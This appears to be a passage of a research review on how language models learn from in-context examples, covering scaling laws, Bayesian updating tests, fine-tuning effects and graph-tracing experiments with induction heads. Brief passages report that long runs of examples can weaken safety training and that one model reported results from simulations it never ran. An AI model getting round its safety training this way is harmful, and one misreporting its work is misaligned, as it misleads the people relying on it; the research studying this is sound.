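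The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on image datasets. Each tenfold increase in examples added 20.6 percentage points of accuracy on satellite images but only 2.0 on a dataset about drug molecules, where the best result came at 40 examples.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much evidence they contain. When Lu and colleagues chose examples whose English wording resembled the sentence to translate, 50 of them worked as well as 250 random ones, and 250 worked as well as 1,000 random ones. Golchin and colleagues had Gemini models sort questions into 50 types. When they added the most similar examples first, so that each new example resembled the question less than the one before, accuracy barely changed after 50, whereas with random examples it was still rising at 200.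 A fitted discount exponent can therefore reflect how the experimenter chose the examples as well as how the model uses them.

Accuracy can also fall as examples are added. Salim and colleagues tested translation to and from Javanese and Sundanese on two models with million-token windows, repeatedly doubling the amount of example text from 128 tokens to about a million. Scores typically peaked between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens and dropped once the examples filled half the window or more. In some settings, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than with no examples at all, and its answers became much longer, a sign that it was no longer handling the prompt normally. The last two measurements are half a million tokens apart, so some drops that look abrupt may have been gradual. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also found that performance rose and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond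 900 examples. A formula in which consistent evidence only accumulates can't produce such a decline. Salim and colleagues suggest that the model's attention spreads too thinly over a very long prompt.

How soon performance declines may depend on what the task requires. *AdapShot* (2026) summarizes work by Zou and colleagues that separates tasks where a model can rely on a few similar examples from tasks where it must learn from all of them. Models still performed well at 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second.

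### What newer models changed

The clearest change since 2024 is on reasoning tasks. In 2024, *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved steadily with more examples on dialogue and knowledge tasks but not on reasoning-heavy ones. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with up to 128 examples that included worked solutions. Models that don't reason at length before answering, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable on reasoning tasks and often got worse with more examples. Models trained to reason first, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, improved almost steadily. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% when given the same 128 examples.

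Chung and colleagues also shuffled each set of examples five times. The differences between orders stayed small on classification tasks but grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks. So for reasoning, an average curve becomes a worse guide to any single run as the context grows.

Worked examples can hurt even in small numbers. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three worked solutions with a plain instruction to reason step by step. On a set of math problems, the examples raised a small Gemma 4 model from 67.7% to 77.9% but lowered Ministral 3, which had less room to improve, from 87.5% to 68.1%. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that 250 to 400 examples worked no better than 8 on math and science benchmarks, partly because more of the answers broke the required format.

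A model's accuracy can plateau even when more examples would provide useful information. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, note that ordinary models often stop improving after a handful of examples when they predict outcomes from tables of data. After the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B further on millions of artificial prediction tasks, its accuracy kept rising as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024.

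There is less evidence on more capable models, and it is less direct. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent for 12 hours on each of 42 tasks, and the model's scores followed an S-curve against the logarithm of time. With a million-token context window, it scored 5.8 points higher than with a 200,000-token window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. But the agent also kept notes in files, so the curve reflects all of its accumulated experience, not just the text in its context.

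### Examples with flipped labels

Flipped labels test whether examples can override what a model learned in training. Bigelow and colleagues used a task from Agarwal and colleagues in which sentiment labels are scrambled. The model Bigelow and colleagues tested needed many more examples to learn the new labels than to adopt a persona, perhaps partly because each example reveals the new meaning of only one label.

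Other flipped tasks gave mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that several small models with different architectures learned flipped labels on classification tasks such as hate-speech detection, with similar learning curves. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a harder task, in which a model reads a list of movements and must answer "No" if they lead back to the start and "Yes" if they don't. Models did very badly with examples alone and much better with fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). Because the model must solve the problem and then reverse its answer, a failure doesn't show which step went wrong.

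### A power law for the next example

Accuracy counts correct answers, whereas the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the answer in the example. The loss is −ln p, which is 4.6 when p is 1%, 0.7 at 50% and 0 at 100%. In many experiments, the average loss falls smoothly as a power law:

loss on the N-th example = L∞ + A/N^α

- L∞ is the floor, the loss that remains however many examples the model reads.
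- A is the part of the loss on the first example that further examples can remove.
- α sets how fast they remove it, and is the same exponent that Bigelow and colleagues use for their discount. If α is 0.5, the removable loss halves each time N quadruples.

With L∞ = 0.1, A = 4 and α = 0.5, the loss is 4.1 on the first example (a probability of 1.7%), 1.1 on the 16th (33%) and 0.35 on the 256th (70%).

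This law gives an infinite loss at N = 0, which would mean that a behavior is impossible without examples. A bounded version replaces N^α with (1 + N/n_c)^α, where n_c is another constant, so the curve levels off at both ends.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from Bayes' rule. They assume that the model weighs up which task it is doing and that every example carries the same evidence. The probability of the next example is then

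p = [ρ₊·P₊^(KN+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(KN+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(KN) + ρ₋·P₋^(KN)]

- ρ₊ is the prior probability of the task in the examples, and ρ₋ that of all the other tasks.
- P₊ is the probability of an example if the model is doing that task, and P₋ its probability if the model is doing another.
- K is the learning efficiency, or how many updates' worth of evidence the model takes from one example. Doubling K halves the number of examples needed.

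The formula is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋. The log-odds of the right task start at ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) and rise by K·ln(P₊/P₋) with each example. So the curve is the previous section's S-curve without a discount, rising from near P₋ to a ceiling at P₊.

Arora and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text from five sources, following Xie and colleagues' design, and compared how well four laws fit the results. They also fitted the laws to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The errors below are relative to the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical error of about 5%.

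| Law | Small networks, whole curve | Small networks, predicted from first 5% | Gemma and Llama models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in log N | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

All four laws fit a complete curve about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that models reason in a Bayesian way, as Arora and colleagues say. The laws differ more when used to predict the last 95% of a curve from the first 5%, where the Bayesian law's error is about a fifth lower than the power law's.

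That advantage depends on how many parameters the law has. In the original version, each source has its own probability for examples from every other source, which takes 31 parameters for five sources. This version fits the whole curve slightly better, but its extrapolation error is 0.182, the worst of all. The version in the table sets many of those probabilities equal and has 16 parameters. Setting them equal in a different way gives an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law. So the success in extrapolation depends as much on which probabilities are set equal as on Bayes' rule.

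### What fine-tuning changes

Under the Bayesian law, fine-tuning could suppress a behavior by lowering the prior of the behavior's task or by lowering P₊. If the prior is 1%, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.1 and K is 0.25, the task becomes more likely than not after about 8 examples. If fine-tuning cuts the prior to 0.01%, this takes about 17 examples, but the probability of the behavior still ends up at 90%. If fine-tuning instead lowers P₊ to 0.3, no number of examples will raise that probability above 30%.

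Arora and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their small networks on text from only one of the five sources. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior moved abruptly to the favored source, so the jump came with added training, not with added context. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities that the networks gave to examples from the other four sources, so it damaged what they had learned about those sources.

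They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It lowered the per-example probabilities of every source, even the preferred one. All four laws fit worse as this training continued, which makes the fitted priors harder to interpret.

The version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions had lower priors for unwanted behaviors than the base version, but with enough examples the fitted belief in those behaviors approached certainty in both. Long runs of examples have also weakened the effect of models' safety training, following a similar curve.

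This comparison covers one small model, and the priors are estimated from a fit rather than measured directly. But together with the results from the small networks, it suggests that whether fine-tuning removes a behavior or only delays it depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues suspect that developers still do too little fine-tuning, relative to the original training, to remove much.

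### How a smooth loss produces a sudden change

A model's loss can fall smoothly even when its behavior changes suddenly. While a behavior is rare, its loss is almost exactly the negative of its log-odds, so the loss can fall a long way before anyone sees the behavior. The table shows an invented case with prior log-odds of −10 and total evidence equal to the square root of N.

| Examples N | Log-odds | Probability p | Loss (−ln p) |
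|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% | 10.0 |
| 4 | −8 | 0.03% | 8.0 |
| 16 | −6 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| 36 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.0 |
| 64 | −2 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 144 | 2 | 88% | 0.1 |
| 196 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Over the first 36 examples, the loss falls by 60%, while the behavior goes from practically never appearing to appearing in about one answer in 55. Over the next 108 examples, it rises to nearly nine answers in ten. The change therefore looks steady in a plot of the loss but sudden in a count of answers. Neither measure reveals a jump, since each row adds the same two units of log-odds.

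The power law and the S-curve differ after the midpoint, though. A power law with α = 0.5 and no floor that also reaches 50% at 100 examples gives 18% at 16 examples and 61% at 196. It doesn't reach 95% until about 18,000 examples, whereas the behavior in the table passes 95% before 196. Bigelow and colleagues use the power law to justify their discount, but their final formula makes the loss fall much faster than a power law once the behavior is common.

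An experimenter could distinguish the S-curve from the curve with a slower ending by measuring how many examples it takes to get from 50% to 95%. The persona experiments support the S-curve, but Bigelow and colleagues chose the personas in a way that favored fast endings, so the slower ending may be more common among behaviors that weren't chosen that way.

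## Whether models update as a Bayesian reasoner would

Coin-flip experiments test the Bayesian account more directly than fitted learning curves do, because anyone can calculate the correct forecast after each flip. They also show that two learners can have the same beliefs at every step while one changes its behavior smoothly and the other jumps, a point the fitted curves don't settle.

### Averaging over hypotheses or selecting one

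A learner can average the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability, or it can select the most probable hypothesis and use only that one's predictions.

Suppose a series of heads and tails comes either from a fair coin or from a machine that always alternates, starting with heads. The initial probability that it comes from the machine is 1%. The machine fits the alternating pattern every time and the coin fits it half the time, so each result that fits doubles the odds that the source is the machine.

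| Flips so far, all fitting the pattern | Probability of the machine | Averaging: next flip fits | Selecting: next flip fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 50% |
| 6 | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 8 | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| 9 | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 100% |

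The selecting learner's forecast jumps from 50% to 100% at the seventh flip, when the machine becomes more probable than the coin, although the machine's probability rises by only 17 percentage points. The averaging learner's forecast never rises by more than nine points on any flip.

Averaging is gradual only if each observation is weak evidence, though. The machine can't produce a flip that breaks the pattern, so one such flip rules the machine out. If it came after ten fitting flips, the averaging learner's forecast would drop from 96% back to 50%.

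Sampling can also make an averaging learner look like a selecting one. Suppose an averaging model sees six flips that fit a pattern, then generates the next ten itself. Each flip it generates becomes part of its context, so about 39% of its continuations follow the pattern for all ten flips, and most of the others break it within a few. Two users with the same context could therefore see very different behavior, even though the probabilities change smoothly.

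### Patterns in binary sequences

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, looked for signs of selection in OpenAI models, mainly the GPT-3.5 family. The models read sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. Depending on the task, they then continued the sequence or judged whether it came from a random process or a non-random algorithm.

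With little context, GPT-3.5 wrote flips that looked random, though it avoided long runs of one side, as people do. In the judgment task, across nine patterns, it was highly confident that a sequence was random up to a certain length, which differed between patterns, and then quickly became highly confident that it wasn't. Results varied more in the continuation task. The gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct version went from random-looking flips to near-perfect repetition, while the older text-davinci-003 changed more smoothly on longer patterns and never became nearly certain of them.

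Bigelow and colleagues interpreted the sharp changes as selection, in which the model searches through separate hypotheses and its behavior switches when a new one becomes the most likely. They warned that capabilities might therefore appear or disappear after a single additional example, and that studies that average over many samples would miss this.

The design avoids two common artifacts. The team measured probabilities instead of counting answers, and a repeating pattern has only one correct continuation, so the curves don't blend different sets of examples. But an S-shaped curve doesn't distinguish selection from averaging. In the coin example, the machine's probability goes from 5% to 95% within about nine flips, which would look sudden on a plot of 50 flips. An averaging learner that reported this probability in the judgment task would produce the same kind of curve.

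The continuation task also makes the change look sharper, because the plotted measure counts only continuations in which six flips in a row fit the pattern. A model could also succeed at this task by copying whatever followed the same flips earlier, without weighing any hypotheses.

In the coin example, the evidence from one flip can move the probability by at most 17 points, so a study would have to find a single flip that moves it further to show selection. Bigelow's later persona formula, which sets the probability of a behavior equal to the belief in a hypothesis, describes averaging.

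### The martingale test

Suppose a model has read 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. It then writes 25 more flips and forecasts the next one. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin. They may push the forecast up in one run and down in another, but over many runs the average should still be 60%. A Bayesian forecaster has this property, called the martingale property, whenever the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

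In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test the Bayesian account. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model lacks the property, its forecast for a patient can depend on which missing patient it simulates first. They call these changes in forecast "introspective hallucinations" because the model's own output causes them.

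One study tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. With 50 real flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 generated flips, more models fell outside that range. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed to match a Bayesian forecaster. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed to do so on short descriptions of patients who might have a symptom and a disease.

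A Bayesian forecaster also becomes more certain at a known rate as data accumulate. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They accept that no language model could pass every version of the test, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error on each flip it generates, it has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations, so the failures on bell-curve numbers are stronger evidence for their conclusion than the drift over 100 coin flips.

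In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models aren't exact Bayesian forecasters and measure, in bits, how much worse they predict the next coin flip than a Bayesian forecaster does. A fair coin flip carries one bit. After 256 flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. For comparison, a forecaster who gives heads a 58% chance when the coin is fair loses about 0.019 extra bits per flip.

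Chlon and colleagues also showed that the expected error from reading data in one arbitrary order is the error that remains after averaging the forecasts over all orders, plus a penalty for using only one order. If the penalty is small, reordering the examples can change a forecast without making it much worse. They traced the order effects to positional encoding, which is how a model represents each token's position in the text.

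Their reply is convincing about the forecasts' accuracy but less helpful about the shape of the learning curve. After 256 flips, the prior hardly matters and counting heads gives almost the same forecast as Bayes' rule, so a small error at that point doesn't show how fast the model got there.

### Right direction, wrong size

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured how models' forecasts of a coin changed as the prompt included more flips. With no flips in the prompt, every model tested favored heads. Telling a model how often the coin landed heads barely changed this bias unless the model had been trained to follow instructions, and even then some bias remained. Actual flips had much more effect. Three flips considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts, though some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the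 error to poor priors and consider the updates broadly Bayesian.

Later work finds more fault with the updates. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%, even though the coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when the same flips arrived in a single message, so the shape of their forecast curves depended partly on how the flips were presented.

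In a second task, the models used a user's movie ratings to infer which of four types the user belonged to, then predicted the user's rating of another movie. Larger models were better at inferring the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. So a model's behavior can lag behind its belief, whereas the persona formula treats the two as equal.

In coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues, lengthening the written record of past tosses soon stopped making two models' forecasts of the next toss firmer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses had only as much influence on the forecast as 17 new tosses, hardly more than a record of 32 had. For Qwen3-8B, a record had as much influence as 3 to 7 new tosses, whether it contained 8 tosses or 64.

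### When the source changes

Gupta and colleagues also switched coins partway through, from one that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips to one that landed heads 25% of the time for the next 50. A Bayesian forecaster that assumed a single coin would end with an estimate near 50% heads. The models adjusted to the new coin faster than that. Gupta and colleagues could describe this by giving older flips less weight, with each new flip multiplying the weight of all earlier ones by a factor γ (unrelated to the γ in the persona formula).

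The best-fitting values of the discount factor γ imply a very short memory, although the paper calls the discount slight. The total weight of all flips cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). For Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.88, so its entire history counted for at most about eight flips. For the instruction-tuned version, γ was 0.47, which allows only about two. The highest value for any model was 0.91, or about 11 flips. Instruction tuning shortened the memory in two of the three pairs of models and lengthened it in the third.

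Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a switch over a much longer context. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, whole numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 numbers, the mean changed abruptly to 700. Because the model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, they could read the probability assigned to each one at every step.

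The mean of the forecast settled quickly near 700, but the spread adjusted more slowly. The spread first widened as the model became highly uncertain, with its forecast covering many possible numbers. It took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value.

This phase counts against pure selection, because a learner that selects would switch directly from one narrow forecast to the other. A simple average of the old and new forecasts doesn't explain it either. An equal mixture would be wide with a mean of 500, but the model's forecast was still wide after its mean had reached 700.

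Sarfati and colleagues found that the model adapted far faster than an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one unchanging bell curve. After 300 new numbers, this observer's expected mean is only 392 and its standard deviation is 196. After 1,000, these figures are 500 and 224.

But the comparison depends on what the observer assumes. Suppose a second observer knows both bell curves and expects a switch about once in 1,000 numbers. A new value of 700 is about 3,000 times as likely under the second curve as under the first, so after seeing one, this observer would consider a switch about three times as likely as not. A third observer, who knows about the switch but has to learn the new spread from scratch, could estimate it to within about 16% from 20 numbers. All three observers follow Bayes' rule, and the model was much faster than the first but probably slower than the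 other two. So the experiment rules out an assumption of a fixed source, but not Bayesian updating.

When the series switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster with each switch. An observer that learns how often the source changes could do this, but one that assumes a fixed source couldn't.

### Reasoning and Bayesian fine-tuning

Newer models can come much closer to Bayes' rule if they write out the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented a set of protein classes and gave models all the probabilities needed to identify a protein from experiments. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 points lower than a Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models came close to the exact answer, and the larger Gemma 4 model matched the agent throughout.

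On a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it execute code, it matched the Bayesian agent on this version too.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in three open models. After reasoning, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they read the full record or a summary. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both formats about the right weight, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record.

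These results apply to problems that a model recognizes as calculations. In the persona experiments, the models had to answer yes or no immediately, with no chance to reason first, so the tests without reasoning are the better guide to persona shifts.

Training can also improve the updates. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied three versions of Gemma-2 9B on a five-round task. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. One version had no special training, another had trained on the user's true choices, and the third had trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including those that turned out to be wrong.

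The Bayes-trained version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The untrained version agreed about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version. So a model can learn to ignore order when it is irrelevant, at least over a few rounds of one task.

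Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined how the models used their beliefs. With probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from internal activations, they recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers. When they inserted a different belief into the Bayes-trained model, its recommendations mostly changed as they should, with a score of 77%. The version trained on true choices scored 52%, close to chance. Putting the Bayes-trained model's decoded beliefs into the exact decision formula gave 86% agreement, barely more than the model's own 84%, so its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs rather than from how it used them.

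A further experiment tested whether the model carries a running belief from round to round or rereads the evidence at the end. Blocking the running belief lowered agreement to 68%, and blocking the rereading lowered it to 56%. The model seems to depend more on rereading, though neither mechanism was enough on its own. Li and colleagues similarly propose that ordinary models keep no running count of the evidence and estimate its weight from the text each time.

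### Which predictions need exact updating

Evidence that keeps adding up can produce an S-curve even if the model doesn't weigh it as Bayes' rule would. Suppose each example adds w to the log-odds. No single example can then move the probability by more than tanh(w/4), which is 12 percentage points if w is 0.5 and 27 if w is 1.1. A model that gives every example too much weight will cross over early and steeply, but it still won't jump. A step above that limit would suggest selection, or an example with unusual weight.

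However, the total evidence may reach a limit. If each new example adds 0.5 to the log-odds and multiplies the weight of the old ones by 0.9, the total can never exceed 5. With a prior of −6 that doesn't fade, the behavior would level off at 27%, short of the crossover, however long the context grew. The coin-toss results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B hint at such a ceiling. In the persona experiments, the behavior approached 100%, so any ceiling there must have been high enough to overcome the prior.

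Other predictions hold only if the model updates exactly. An exact Bayesian reasoner would respond the same way to a record and to a complete summary of it, and equal amounts of evidence for and against a hypothesis would cancel out in any order. But with the fading just described, seven recent contrary examples would be enough to cancel fifty earlier supporting ones. If the data were exchangeable, text that an exact reasoner had written itself also wouldn't shift its forecast on average. The martingale failures mean that a language model's forecast might drift without new evidence.

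Predicting the crossover point from the content of the examples requires knowing how much weight the model will give them. The largest open models that Li and colleagues tested gave 64 tosses a weight that was off by a factor of 2.5 on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With an error that large, a crossover predicted at 100 examples could come at 40 or at 250.

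## Graph tracing: new representations or copying

The best-known claim of a kink in a model's accuracy as its context grows comes from graph tracing, a task in which the model continues a random walk over a hidden arrangement of words. *ICLR*, by Park and colleagues, links the kink to a sudden reorganization inside the model. Later experiments attributed most of the model's accuracy to a simple copying mechanism, so it is unclear whether such a kink is evidence that a model has learned something new.

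### A walk on a hidden grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words on a 4×4 grid, with no link between a word's position and its meaning. For example, the rows might be:

- apple, house, box, rock
- bird, milk, sand, car
- math, plane, sun, code
- egg, opera, mango, phone

Two words are neighbors if they are side by side or one is directly above the other. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbor, which produces a text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model reads only this string of words, with no instructions or description of the grid. Every word is a single token, so N here is the number of words.

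After each word, the experimenters add up the probabilities that the model gives to that word's neighbors. If the neighbors of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them 50% and 30%, the score is 0.8. The score includes all the neighbors because the walk moves at random, so the model can't predict which one comes next. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19.

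Most of the experiments used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues also tested hexagonal grids and rings. For the rings, the context was random pairs of neighbors instead of a continuous walk.

### A slow phase and a fast phase

Accuracy rises very slowly at first and then much faster. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reports a reproduction in which accuracy on the 4×4 grid reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

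Park and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of N and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The breakpoint came later on larger graphs, following a power law in graph size. The same two phases appeared on grids, rings and hexagonal grids of many sizes. Park and colleagues compare the breakpoint to a second-order phase transition, in which a quantity changes continuously but its slope changes suddenly. In some appendix captions they call the change "discontinuous", but a fit of two lines that meet can't support that stronger claim.

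The fit doesn't establish a kink either, because fitting two straight lines gives a best meeting point for any curve that bends, including a smooth S-curve. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted the S-curve formula to the same kind of data. Distinguishing a kink from a steep bend would require comparing both fits on individual walks.

Park and colleagues considered whether the model was just repeating neighbors it had already seen. A perfect copier would give a valid answer as soon as the current word had appeared before. If all n words are equally likely at each step, the chance that the current word has appeared in the previous N words is 1 − ((n−1)/n)^N. With 16 words, that is 64% after 16 steps, 87% after 32 and 98% after 64. This curve rises fastest at the start, whereas Llama's accuracy rises slowly at first. A copier that needs to see a word twice didn't match the data either, so they concluded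 that the model was probably doing more than copying.

However, this only rules out very fast copiers. Suppose a copier starts repeating what followed a word only after the word has appeared ten times, perhaps because it takes time to override the model's usual predictions about what follows "apple". With 16 words, about 3% will have appeared ten times after 80 steps, just over half after 160 and more than 90% after 240. This copier has a slow phase and a fast phase, although it has no information about the grid as a whole. With twice as many words, it would need about twice as much context, so its transition point would also follow a power law in graph size. The threshold of ten is invented, but the example shows that neither the two phases nor the power law rules out copying.

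*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses its own version of the task and interprets similar reference curves more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible.

### The grid in the activations

The evidence for reorganization comes from the model's internal activations. Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations in a late layer over its recent occurrences, which gave one list of 4,096 numbers per word. They then plotted the words in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The plot showed no grid when there was little context, but with enough context the words formed a slightly distorted copy of the hidden grid.

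The effect depends on the layer. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle still dominated the plot, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth components. Even so, the model's predictions followed the usual order at first, quickly abandoned it and later switched to the new one.

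To measure alignment with the graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighboring words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of neighbors i and j

Here h_i is the average activation for word i. Lower energy means neighbors are closer together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly, and Park and colleagues inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

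That order of events fits their account but doesn't show that one causes the other. In a small causal test, they also shifted the last word's activation along the plot's two main directions to the position of a different word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift. Shifting along three directions raised this to 68%. They concluded that these directions have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

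### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues suggest that the kink may resemble percolation. In bond percolation, links appear at random between points that start out separate. While there are few links, the points form only small clusters. Past a critical number of links, one large cluster forms. In a very large network, this cluster's share of the points grows continuously from zero starting at the critical number, so the curve of its share against the number of links has a kink there.

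Under the energy formula, a network in separate pieces has the lowest energy when all the words in each piece sit at the same point. A plot would then show which piece each word belongs to, but not how the words are arranged within it. So if the model's activations do minimize the energy, a recognizable grid can appear only after the pieces have joined.

Park and colleagues warn that the "analogy is still loose". Their graphs are small, which would blur the transition. They say a proper test would require graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

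The grid experiments are also hard to explain as percolation, because a single walk never jumps. The links it has crossed always form one connected piece, with no separate clusters to join. Percolation could still apply if the model registers only some of the steps it reads, but then the critical point would depend on how the model registers them. The ring experiments are a better match because their random pairs can form separate pieces.

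### How an induction circuit solves the task

Arditi proposes a simpler explanation based on induction circuits, which Olsson and colleagues had studied in 2022. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction circuit combines two kinds:

- A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it.
- An induction head finds the positions that came just after earlier occurrences of the current token, and raises the probability of the tokens there.

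Together they follow the rule that if B came after A earlier, B is likely to come after A again. On the example grid, a walk might begin "apple bird milk house apple house apple". The first four words are new, so the circuit has nothing to copy. At the second "apple", it predicts "bird", because "bird" followed "apple" before. The walk goes to "house" instead, but the prediction still gets full credit because "bird" is a neighbor of "apple". At the second "house", the circuit predicts "apple", which is also valid. At the third "apple", it can divide its prediction between "bird" and "house", the only two neighbors of that corner.

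Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors, so copying never produces an invalid step. The circuit could therefore get a perfect score without representing rows, columns or distances.

### What happens without the copying heads

To test this explanation, Arditi ranked the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated strings of random tokens. Arditi then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero and repeated the grid task on 16 walks.

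| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy with a long context |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | just under 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The random heads exclude the top 32 of each kind. Removing the random heads did little damage, so the large drops don't come just from disabling many components at once.

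Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy, but it still rose with more context, whereas removing the top previous-token heads stopped it from improving. The continued rise could come from the weaker induction heads that remained or from another mechanism, and this experiment can't distinguish between them.

The activation plots give stronger evidence against Park and colleagues' order of events. Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid visible but lowered accuracy to 0.40, so a clear grid isn't enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted both the grid and the predictions.

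These heads also matter outside the grid task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that removing induction heads from models with about 3 billion parameters made them worse at tasks taught by examples and at predicting the later parts of ordinary texts. The damage was greatest in models that reuse or duplicate layers.

### How mixing neighbors draws a grid

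If the model only copies, the grid in its activations still needs an explanation. Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each position. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbor, so the average of the activations for "milk" over many occurrences contains "milk" plus a blend of its neighbors "bird", "house", "plane" and "sand".

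A toy model shows that this blending is enough to produce the plot. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random list of 4,096 numbers, which showed no grid when plotted. Arditi then changed each word's list by adding the average of its neighbors' lists, and the new plot showed a clear 4×4 grid.

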